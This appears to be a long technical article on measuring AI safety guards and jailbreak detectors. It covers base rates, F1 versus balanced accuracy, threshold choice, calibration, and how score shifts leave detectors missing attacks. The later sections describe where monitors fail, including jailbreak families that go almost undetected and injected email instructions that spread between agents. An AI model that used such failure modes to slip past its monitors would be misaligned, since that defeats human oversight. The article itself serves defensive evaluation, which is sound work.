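π / (1 − π) = (TPR_B·FPR_A − TPR_A·FPR_B) / (TPR_A − TPR_B)

For these guards the right-hand side is (0.080 − 0.0095) / 0.15 = 0.47, which corresponds to a base rate of 32%. Both guards have an F1 of 0.88 at that base rate. Guard A has the higher F1 when the base rate is above 32%, and guard B does when it is below.

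If guard A has the higher TPR, the right-hand side of the formula is positive only when guard B has the higher likelihood ratio. The F1 ranking of two guards therefore reverses at some base rate exactly when one catches more of the harmful items and the other has the higher likelihood ratio. If the same guard is higher on both measures, it has the higher F1 at every base rate. As π approaches 100%, the F1 ranking depends only on TPR, and as π approaches zero, it depends only on likelihood ratio.

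Brabec and colleagues plotted the F1 of two classifiers against the base rate and found the same kind of crossing. They warn that researchers could exploit it by picking a base rate at which their own classifier wins. The base rate can also favor one classifier without anyone intending it. Red-teamed test sets, for example, have high base rates, so F1 scores on them favor guards that flag readily.

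### Do rankings carry over to any base rate?

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that check whether a scientific paper's references are real. About 54% of the 1,119 references behind their main results are fabricated or wrong, whereas they put the rate in real submissions at around 2%. After recalculating precision at rates from 0.5% to 30%, they conclude that a benchmark's ranking of the programs "transfers unchanged to any deployment prevalence".

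Changing the base rate does not change how the checkers rank on precision, as long as each model's TPR and FPR stay fixed. In the odds formula, a new base rate multiplies every checker's odds by the same number. When the base rate rises from 2% to 30%, precision rises from 10.7% to 71.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 (likelihood ratio 5.9), from 4.0% to 46.6% for GPT-5.1 (2.0), and from 2.6% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 (1.3).

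Changing only the base rate can reverse which of two models has the higher F1, as the TPRs and FPRs published by Kim and colleagues show. On their benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 has an F1 of 0.727 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.627, the lowest of the twelve language models in the main comparison. DeepSeek catches 91% of the bad references but wrongly flags 70% of the good ones, while Gemini catches 48% and wrongly flags 5%. With the same TPRs and FPRs at a base rate of 2%, DeepSeek's F1 would be 0.05 and Gemini's would be 0.24. The ranking reverses at a base rate of about 40%, not far below the benchmark's own rate.

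Gemini's F1 of 0.24 is the highest of the twelve at that base rate, followed by Opus 4.7 at 0.19. Gemini's lead over Opus 4.7 depends on leaving out the 3% of references that Gemini declined to judge, as the published rates do. If those count as flags, both models score 0.19. Gemini scores higher than DeepSeek either way. Kim and colleagues do not contradict this, since they compare F1 only within one set of references, but a reader who applied the sentence about rankings to the same paper's F1 column would choose the wrong model.

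Even the ranking by precision depends on the operating points staying fixed. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with papers from 2024 and 2025, which were too recent for many of the models to have seen in training, GPT-5.1's FPR rose from 41% to 76%. Its likelihood ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.26, while DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at about 1.3, so GPT-5.1 lost its clear lead in precision. A prevalence shift could not have caused this. The scores of real references had changed, and adjusting for π does not correct for that.

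### Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy

Evaluators who worry about uneven classes often turn to macro-F1. It is the average of two F1 scores, one that treats harmful items as the class to find and one that treats harmless items that way. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, collects the reasons researchers give for choosing it, and a typical one is that it gives every class equal weight. (A second metric, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall across the classes, goes by the same name, and Opitz notes that the two can differ by as much as 0.5.)

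Opitz proposes a strict test for whether a metric depends on the base rate. The metric must stay the same when all the counts for one true class are multiplied by any positive number, as if the dataset had more or fewer items of that class with the same pattern of errors. Macro-F1 fails because it averages the F1 scores of the two classes, and each score depends on precision. For guard A, macro-F1 falls from 0.92 at a base rate of 50% to 0.76 at 7% and 0.53 at 0.7%. Guard B's values at the same base rates are 0.89, 0.91 and 0.75, so guard A still ranks higher at 50% and lower at the other two.

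*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that macro-F1 is robust to prevalence, because of the classifier it simulates. That classifier gives the correct answer with a fixed probability p and otherwise guesses at random in proportion to how common each class is. It therefore guesses "harmful" less often as harm becomes rarer, and its FPR is (1 − p)π, where π is the base rate. With p = 0.9, the FPR is 5% at a base rate of 50% and 0.1% at a base rate of 1%. Macro-F1 is then exactly (1 + p)/2 at any base rate. This result is correct for the simulated classifier, but the FPR of a guard with a fixed threshold does not fall just because harmful messages become rarer.

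Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, passes Opitz's test because TPR is computed only from positive examples and FPR only from negative ones. It is 0.925 for guard A and 0.895 for guard B on any dataset that contains both classes. A classifier that flags everything always scores 0.5.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge, meaning a classifier that researchers use to measure how often different chatbots break a rule. The difference between two chatbots' flagged shares equals the true difference in how often they break the rule multiplied by TPR − FPR, which follows from the formula for the flagged share. A judge with a larger TPR − FPR therefore shrinks real differences less, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as TPR − FPR. In simulations with randomly drawn judges and chatbots, balanced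 accuracy selected the judge that ranked the chatbots best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had TPRs and FPRs anywhere between 0 and 1, so many of them were far worse than any guard a company would use.

One of the paper's real cases compares two judges on 1,000 replies, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The more sensitive judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the other replies, while the more cautious one caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. The sensitive judge has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), but the cautious judge has the higher F1 (0.47 to 0.45). By the crossing formula, their F1 scores would be equal at a base rate of about 11.5%, so with a few dozen more violations in the sample, the sensitive judge would have had the higher F1 too.

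Collot and colleagues call the cautious judge the wrong choice. Their argument is sound for comparing chatbots, but an operator filtering live traffic has a different purpose. Balanced accuracy gives one percentage point of FPR the same weight as one point of TPR at every base rate, but at a base rate of 0.7% there are 142 harmless messages for each harmful one. Guard A has higher balanced accuracy than guard B, and on 100,000 such messages it would catch 105 more harmful messages and wrongly flag 8,937 more harmless ones. That is 85 extra false positives for each extra catch, which may be acceptable if a missed message could lead to a death, but probably not if each flag blocks a paying customer.

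## How the best threshold depends on base rate, costs and calibration

An operator who moves a guard to traffic with a different base rate can also change its threshold. Operators commonly choose the threshold with the highest F1, the one with the lowest total cost of errors, or the lowest one that keeps the FPR within a false-positive budget. In a pure prevalence shift, the F1 and cost rules lead to a new threshold, but the false-positive budget does not.

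### The rules applied to one guard

Suppose a guard gives only five scores, which are calibrated on a dataset where half the items are harmful. So 90% of the items scored 0.90 in that dataset are harmful.

| Score | Share of harmful items | Share of harmless items | TPR, flagging this score and above | FPR, flagging this score and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 59.4% | 0.6% | 59.4% | 0.6% |
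| 0.90 | 27.0% | 3.0% | 86.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.50 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 96.4% | 13.6% |
| 0.10 | 3.0% | 27.0% | 99.4% | 40.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 59.4% | 100% | 100% |

A change in prevalence alone leaves all these numbers unchanged. The next table gives the lowest score the operator should flag under each rule, assuming a missed harmful item is 20 times as bad as a false positive and the false-positive budget is 4%.

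| Base rate | Highest F1 | Lowest cost | FPR of 4% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a 1% base rate, an operator who kept the F1 threshold from the balanced data would get an F1 of 0.12. Moving the threshold to 0.99 would raise F1 to 0.54. Changing the threshold alone can therefore recover some of the F1 that a guard loses when harm becomes rare.

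### The highest F1

F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged items and harmful items. Flagging one more item, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so the operator should stop flagging when p falls to half of F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that for calibrated scores the best threshold is half the best attainable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5.

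*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) uses calculus to derive the same result in a form that also covers uncalibrated scores. An item whose score equals the best threshold has a probability of harm equal to half the F1 at that threshold, whatever the threshold's value.

The invented guard's best F1 is 0.92, 0.79 and 0.54 at the three base rates, so an item needs a true probability of harm of at least 0.46, 0.39 and 0.27, respectively, to be flagged. The required probability falls as harm becomes rarer, but the threshold on the guard's score rises from 0.50 to 0.99 because the same score corresponds to a much lower probability of harm when harm is rare.

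Under this rule, whether an item is flagged also depends on the other items in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% probability of being positive is flagged if no other item in the batch has a higher probability. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% probability, the threshold is about 33% and the same item isn't flagged. This dependence is hard to justify for a filter that blocks individual messages.

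Rare categories can get F1 thresholds that are far too low. Lipton and colleagues trained a system to assign 26,853 subject terms to medical articles and set a separate F1 threshold for each term. The system then assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. One was "Platypus", which had a threshold of 0.00023 and scores that carried almost no information. A moderation system with a separate F1 threshold for each category of harm could fail in the same way.

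Choosing the threshold by trial on labelled data is unreliable when positives are rare, because chance then strongly affects F1. Lipton and colleagues simulated uninformative scores, for which flagging everything is best. At low base rates, the threshold that looked best often flagged only a small fraction of items, even with a million examples per run.

### The lowest cost

Flagging an item with probability p of harm has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when p is above

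p* = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

With a cost ratio of 20, p* is 1/21, or 4.8%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula that also includes the costs of correct decisions, such as the time a reviewer spends on a correct flag. Elkan notes that the best decision can be to act on the less probable class. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

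If the scores are calibrated for the current traffic, p* does not depend on the base rate. The operator has to move the threshold only because the guard's scores still reflect the old base rate. On the invented guard's original scale, a true probability of 4.8% corresponds to a score of 0.05 at a 50% base rate, 0.31 at 10% and 0.83 at 1%. The thresholds in the table are the next scores this guard can give.

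*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applied this kind of cost to six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, using each model's own verdicts. When at most 5% of content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost. It wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. If both errors cost the same, these rates imply a cost of about 0.12 per item at a 5% base rate. Flagging nothing would cost 0.05, so none of the six would be worth running at its default threshold. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false flag, flagging nothing costs 0.50 and the best of the six, Qwen2.5-32B, costs about 0.22.

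### A false-positive budget

To keep the false positive rate at 1%, an operator can score 10,000 harmless items and set the threshold so that the guard flags the 100 highest. This threshold depends only on the scores of harmless items, so it stays valid at any base rate as long as those scores don't change. If the operator instead uses unlabelled traffic in which 1% of items are harmful, and those items score highest, the flagged 1% will all be harmful and the threshold will be too high.

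Even when the classifier meets the budget, its precision falls as the base rate falls. If the limit is instead on the total number of flags, such as the number that reviewers can read in a day, the threshold that meets it depends on the base rate. At a threshold of 0.90, the invented guard flags 45% of all items when the base rate is 50% and 4.4% when it is 1%.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

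Instead of moving the threshold, an operator can convert the scores. The earlier formula for the odds that a flag is right also works for a single score, if the likelihood ratio compares how common that score is among harmful and harmless items. A pure prevalence shift changes only the base-rate odds. If the old base rate is π and the new one is π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

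A score of 0.9 that is calibrated on data with a base rate of 50% has odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate drops to 1%, the base-rate odds drop from 1 to 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9/99, a probability of about 8%. The original score would have to be 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1, to correspond to a probability of 50% at the new base rate.

Elkan proves this correction for two classes, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives it for any number of classes. Moving the threshold on the old scores would flag the same items, but the corrected scores are easier to use because an operator can compare them directly with p*.

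The score used by the guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) makes the base-rate assumption explicit. It is the log-probability of the text if it were unsafe minus its log-probability if it were safe, both estimated by the guard. The guard flags scores above zero, but a zero score means a 50% probability of harm only when harmful and harmless items are equally common. At a 1% base rate, the threshold for a 50% probability would be ln 99, or about 4.6. Lek and colleagues kept the threshold at zero and used 0.5 for the other guards they tested, partly because the real base rate is often unknown.

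The old base rate, at which the guard's scores are calibrated, may also be unknown, because developers often train guards on mixtures of datasets that they do not publish.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

Saerens and colleagues compare two ways to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled data. The simpler one rearranges the earlier formula for the flagged share:

π′ = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

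If a guard with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.79% of new traffic, the estimated base rate is (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 1%. When harm is rare, this estimate is very sensitive to the FPR. If the true FPR is 1.5%, the same flagged share implies a base rate of only 0.37%.

The other method, an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, uses the scores themselves:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
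2. Correct every original score for the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the invented guard on traffic with a true base rate of 10%, the estimate starts at 50% and falls to 19.3%, 12.6%, 10.8%, 10.3% and 10.1%. It converges because the average corrected score equals the true base rate only when the correction uses that rate.

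Saerens and colleagues tested both methods with a small neural network trained on balanced artificial data. When 10% of the test items were positive, the EM method estimated 14.7% on average and the flagged-share method estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while using the true base rate gave 94.0%. The lowest base rate they tested was 10%, and an error of several percentage points would make an estimate useless for traffic in which 1% of items are harmful.

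Both methods, like the correction, assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same across datasets. According to Saerens and colleagues, this holds if the people who build the training set choose examples only by their class. But red-teamers and researchers who search for harmful keywords also choose by content, and scores within each class do shift between real datasets.

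The correction and the EM method also need scores that were calibrated at the old base rate. An overconfident guard might give a harmless message a score of 0.9999. Correcting this from a 50% to a 1% base rate lowers it only to 0.99.

### How far guards are from calibrated

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and, for each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, giving bins with more predictions more weight. A guard that is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of 15%.

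Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. WildGuard's calibration error ranged from 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a model can have a high F1 even when its scores are poor estimates of probability.

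A change in base rate can create calibration error by itself. The invented guard has none at a 50% base rate, but at 1% its scores overstate the probability of harm by 11 percentage points on average. WildGuard's results partly fit this pattern. Its calibration error is low on the two prompt sets that contain only harmful items and higher on ToxicChat (19.8%), where 13% of items are harmful. But the error is higher still on OpenAI's moderation set, where 31% are harmful, so the base rate cannot be the only cause.

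Newer guards have made errors of similar size in tests. Lek and colleagues measured 13 guards on seven datasets, and the table shows six of those guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. PHTest contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, while most of the replies in BeaverTails are harmful.

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails | PHTest | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
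| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 4.0% | 16.0% | 14.2% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.7% | 7.1% | 26.6% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 8.0% | 20.6% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 5.4% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 11.8% | 15.5% | 27.1% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 23.5% | 13.8% |

The two Llama Guard models do well on PHTest and badly on BeaverTails, while WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard do the reverse. The ranking by average error therefore depends on the mix of mostly harmful and mostly harmless datasets. Error rates also vary between studies. For example, WildGuard's error on OpenAI's moderation set is 20.6% here and 33.8% in Liu and colleagues' tests.

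Hu measured calibration separately for each class. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items, had a calibration error of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. Its overall error was 37% because half the items were harmful. On ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the overall error would be close to 73%.

### Repairing the scores

Before computing the score, temperature scaling divides the difference between the log-probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by a number T, which researchers fit on labelled data. A T of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling never changes a verdict at that threshold, but it does change verdicts at other fixed thresholds. With T at 2, a threshold of 0.9 flags only items whose original score was at least 0.988.

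Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The researcher gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The researcher then divides the guard's later probabilities by these and rescales them to sum to one, which removes the guard's bias towards one of the two words. This multiplies the odds by a constant, as the base-rate correction does, so it can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. Batch calibration works the same way but divides by the guard's average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled items.

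| Method | Effect on the odds of harm | Original score that becomes 0.5 | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Raises them to the power 1/T | 0.5 | Labelled items |
| Base-rate correction | Multiplies them by a constant | 0.99, for a move from 50% to 1% | Old and new base rates |
| Contextual calibration | Multiplies them by a constant | The score of an empty input | None |
| Batch calibration | Multiplies them by a constant | The average score in the batch | Unlabelled items |

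How well temperature scaling works depends on the data used to fit the temperature, T. Hu fitted T on half of a balanced pool of items and tested it on the other half, and the calibration error of six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that calibration error fell from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard that outputs only a label. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest and applied it to other datasets, where it helped much less. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. On one prompt set, Llama Guard's error fell from 28.6% to 26.0% when they fitted T on XSTest, and to 19.9% when they fitted it on 100 examples from the same source as the test data.

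A temperature fitted on balanced data cannot correct for rare harm, because a score of 0.5 is still 0.5 after temperature scaling. An operator also needs to apply the base-rate correction after scaling.

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the average error of most guards, but it can raise error on individual datasets. Llama Guard 2 gives an empty prompt a score of 0.011, so after the adjustment it flags anything that originally scored above 0.011. Its error fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 15.9% to 22.8% on ToxicChat and from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation set. Its average error still fell, from 22.9% to 20.0%, because three of the seven prompt sets are mostly or entirely harmful. For WildGuard, which gives an empty prompt a score of 0.005, even the average error rose. The method helped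 on ToxicChat when it raised the threshold, as it did for the Defensive version of Aegis-Guard, whose error there fell from 20.5% to 9.5%.

Batch calibration is riskier when harm is rare. It makes the average score the new threshold, so if the average is 0.02, the guard flags everything that scores above 0.02. The base-rate correction would raise the threshold instead.

Developers can also improve calibration during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards for semantic robustness cut the error of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%, although with one version of the method the average across all models was still 29%. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained with a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. The guard decided only the items on which its confidence passed a threshold tuned on development data, and sent the rest to a reviewer. On three benchmarks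 with unfamiliar formats, it decided 73% to 78% of the items, while a version trained without the penalty decided far fewer.

### Thresholds in practice

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) measured how F1 changes with the threshold on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The paper concludes that the usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice and may understate how well a guard performs. For Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard, F1 barely changed with the threshold. It flagged too many items at nearly every setting, so moving the threshold could not fix the problem.

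A peak near 0.1 also means that the two guards' scores were too low for these data. About half the items are harmful in two of the benchmark's three subsets. Flagging everything in those subsets gives an F1 of about 0.67, so the best F1 must be at least that high. The half-of-F1 rule then implies that items scoring about 0.1 were harmful at least about a third of the time.

A threshold of 0.1 is not necessarily good for ordinary chatbot traffic. At a 1% base rate, if the distribution of scores within each class stayed the same, only 0.5% to 1% of the items scoring about 0.1 would be harmful. Flagging them would make sense only if a miss were at least 100 times as bad as a false positive.

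## What happens when a threshold set on one dataset is used on another

The calculations so far assume that harmful and harmless items each keep the same score distribution when the base rate changes. These distributions often also change in a new dataset, and the base-rate correction cannot account for that.

### A test that needs only harmless items

A guard's FPR depends on its threshold and on the scores of harmless items. Suppose a threshold gives an FPR of 5% on one collection of harmless prompts and 20% on another. Both collections have a base rate of zero, so the base rate cannot explain the difference. A larger share of the prompts in the second collection must score above the threshold, which is a score shift.

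Chance and wrong labels can imitate a small shift. If *m* harmless items set the threshold for an FPR of α and *n* other items test it, the standard error of the measured FPR is about

√(α(1 − α)(1/m + 1/n))

If a threshold is set for a 5% FPR on 200 harmless items and tested on 500 others, sampling alone gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a measured FPR of 7% is weak evidence that the true rate differs from 5%. Harmful items mislabeled as harmless also inflate the measured FPR. If 2% of the "harmless" items are really harmful and the guard catches 80% of those, a true FPR of 5% will be measured as 6.5%.

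Mixed traffic is less useful for this test because its scores also change with the base rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when recent scores stop resembling a reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, but the reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so, as Leong points out, the alarms reflected the mix of classes as well as the wording. A change in the base rate alone can have a large effect. If the base rate for the invented guard from the previous section falls from 50% to 1%, the statistic is 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

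The FPR can stay the same even when the scores of harmful items have shifted, because it is calculated only from harmless items. An operator needs labelled harmful items to detect such a shift.

### What moves the scores

The same threshold can flag a larger share of harmless items in a dataset where those items resemble harmful ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold of an activation probe to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a safety dataset. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the probe flagged 5.3% of the safe half of XSTest, whose prompts are harmless but sound dangerous.

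Writing style also matters. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using attacks and ordinary text from 17 sources. Fomin tested a probe on each source after training it on the other 16. A probe trained on some of the harmless emails from the company Enron wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest, but a probe that had seen none of them flagged 17.4%. Among the other four harmless sources, the FPR ranged from 0.4% on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to 7.6% on a set of varied prompts. The threshold was always 0.5, but each figure comes from a separately trained probe.

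A probe can learn to recognize a source instead of an attack. Eleven of the 17 sources contain only malicious or only harmless items, so recognizing the source is often enough to get the label right. Fomin trained another classifier that identified a prompt's source from features of its activations 96.6% of the time. That accuracy does not prove that such shortcuts cause the false positives on new sources. When Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts, the average AUROC on mixed sources changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

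Longer texts can raise the FPR even if the guard treats every passage the same way. Fomin ran Meta's PromptGuard 2, a small attack detector, on 512-token chunks and kept the highest score, so a longer text had more chances to cross the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* independent chances as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the false-positive probability of each. By this formula, a harmless text of ten chunks has a 9.6% chance of being flagged if the false-positive probability is 1% per chunk.

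### Two shifts with the same FPR

An operator cannot tell from the rise in FPR how much detection they would lose by raising the threshold to correct it. Suppose harmless and harmful scores follow normal distributions of the same width, with the harmful scores centred three standard deviations higher. The operator sets the threshold for an FPR of 5%, and then scores rise by one standard deviation, either for all items or only for harmless ones.

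| Change in scores | FPR, old threshold | TPR, old threshold | AUROC | TPR after resetting the threshold to a 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 0.98 | 91% |
| All scores rise | 26% | 99% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Only harmless scores rise | 26% | 91% | 0.92 | 64% |

When all scores rise together, the guard ranks items as before, and a higher threshold restores the old operating point. When only harmless scores rise, they overlap more with the harmful ones, so the higher threshold restores the false positive rate but the guard then misses 36% of harmful items instead of 9%. Published tests show both patterns.

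### From curated prompts to real users

The most detailed test of this kind comes from Tehabsim and colleagues, who studied jailbreak detectors on four chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors read signals inside the chat model:

- MTK, the main detector in the study, compares a prompt's activations at successive layers with those of 1,600 harmless and harmful reference prompts.
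- GradSafe compares the changes that a prompt would cause in the model's parameters during training with those caused by safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for activity associated with refusing a request.
- A linear probe, the simplest kind of activation probe, learns from the same reference prompts as MTK.

The fifth detector, a baseline, measures perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a language model.

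The researchers set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 Dolly prompts and applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of two logs of real user chats, ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK's FPR on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four chat models, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% target. On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which also stayed below 5% on ToxicChat.

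The threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so an FPR somewhat above 5% could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if chance were the only cause, the measured FPR would be below about 9% in 95% of cases. Even after a correction for the number of comparisons, most combinations exceeded this limit, including 16 of the 20 on ToxicChat.

They also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one. Its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Some harmful prompts may remain, because WildChat's harmless labels come from a classifier. But the overruns were about as large on ToxicChat, where people had labelled all but the most clearly harmless messages.

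Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. Dolly was an especially poor choice for setting the thresholds of MTK and the linear probe, whose harmless reference examples included other Dolly prompts. Both gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold.

The researchers then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-2. Detection is the average TPR over twelve families of jailbreaks.

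| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | FPR on ToxicChat after reset | Detection after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
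| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Resetting the thresholds corrected the FPR as intended, but MTK's detection rate fell by about 40 points. The jailbreaks and their scores were the same before and after the reset. MTK had detected 96.5% of them at a 5% FPR because the harmless prompts came from Dolly. Real users' harmless prompts score closer to the jailbreaks, and an evaluation that used only Dolly would not have shown this overlap.

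### Good ranking with little detection

After a threshold reset, AUROC is a poor guide to how many attacks a detector catches. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962 on Llama-3. With its threshold set on real users' prompts for a 1% FPR, it detected 17.4% of jailbreaks on average. The best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, detected 41.6%.

A family of attacks can have a high AUROC and still escape detection entirely. If every attack in a family scored higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the family's AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks. MTK's results on Llama-3 include a family much like this, with an AUROC of 0.918 and a TPR of 0.2% at the 5% budget. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85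 or higher and a TPR below 20%.

When a detector gives attacks similar scores, a small change in the threshold can determine whether it catches them. For one attack family on Llama-2, MTK's TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator who resets the threshold on a few hundred prompts could get either TPR by chance.

### Stricter thresholds

Choosing a very strict threshold at the start may not be enough to allow for score shift. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that answer email. A malicious instruction in one email can spread if an agent copies it into a reply, so the guardrail compares each reply with the records the agent has read and flags close matches. But harmless replies also match closely when people ask the agent to quote a message or reuse a template.

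Xiao set a guardrail threshold for each of two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, using 192 legitimate replies from each. Xiao chose each threshold so that the guardrail would flag at most three of those replies, and it flagged none. Xiao then changed the wording of the requests and the format of the records, and collected another 192 legitimate replies from each model. At the same thresholds, the guardrail flagged 15 of the new replies from gpt-6-luna (7.8%) and 69 from gpt-6.1-sol (35.9%).

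The strict threshold also removed nearly all detection. In Xiao's attack tests, 19 replies from gpt-6-luna carried an instruction that the next two agents in the chain obeyed. The guardrail caught 11 of them at its default threshold of 0.5 and one at the strict threshold. (None of the replies from gpt-6.1-sol spread the instruction.)

Half of the legitimate replies in the test involved quotation or template reuse, so the false positive rates are not estimates for ordinary email. The wording and the record formats changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. In an earlier experiment, where the new requests used the same templates as the old ones, the guardrail produced no false alerts at the strict threshold but missed all 13 attacks that spread.

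Phishing filters can fail in the same way. *CyberCane* (2026) reports that three standard classifiers, with thresholds set for a 1% FPR on older email collections, flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages in a 2025 collection. Even with thresholds that allowed no false positives on the older data, the best of the three flagged 8.9%. *CyberCane*'s own system stayed closer to the targets, flagging 5.4% with the 1% threshold and 1.2% with the zero-false-positive threshold, so the size of the increase also depends on the classifier.

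### When the model underneath changes

Scores can shift even when the prompts stay the same, because updating a chatbot changes the activations that a probe reads. Shire and Kim trained probes on one version of a model, set the threshold for an FPR of 1%, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates to public models.

The largest change came from replacing Mistral-7B, a base model trained only to predict text, with the version trained to follow instructions. The update raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, so the TPR rose from 39.6% to 79.1% and the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and it changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons.

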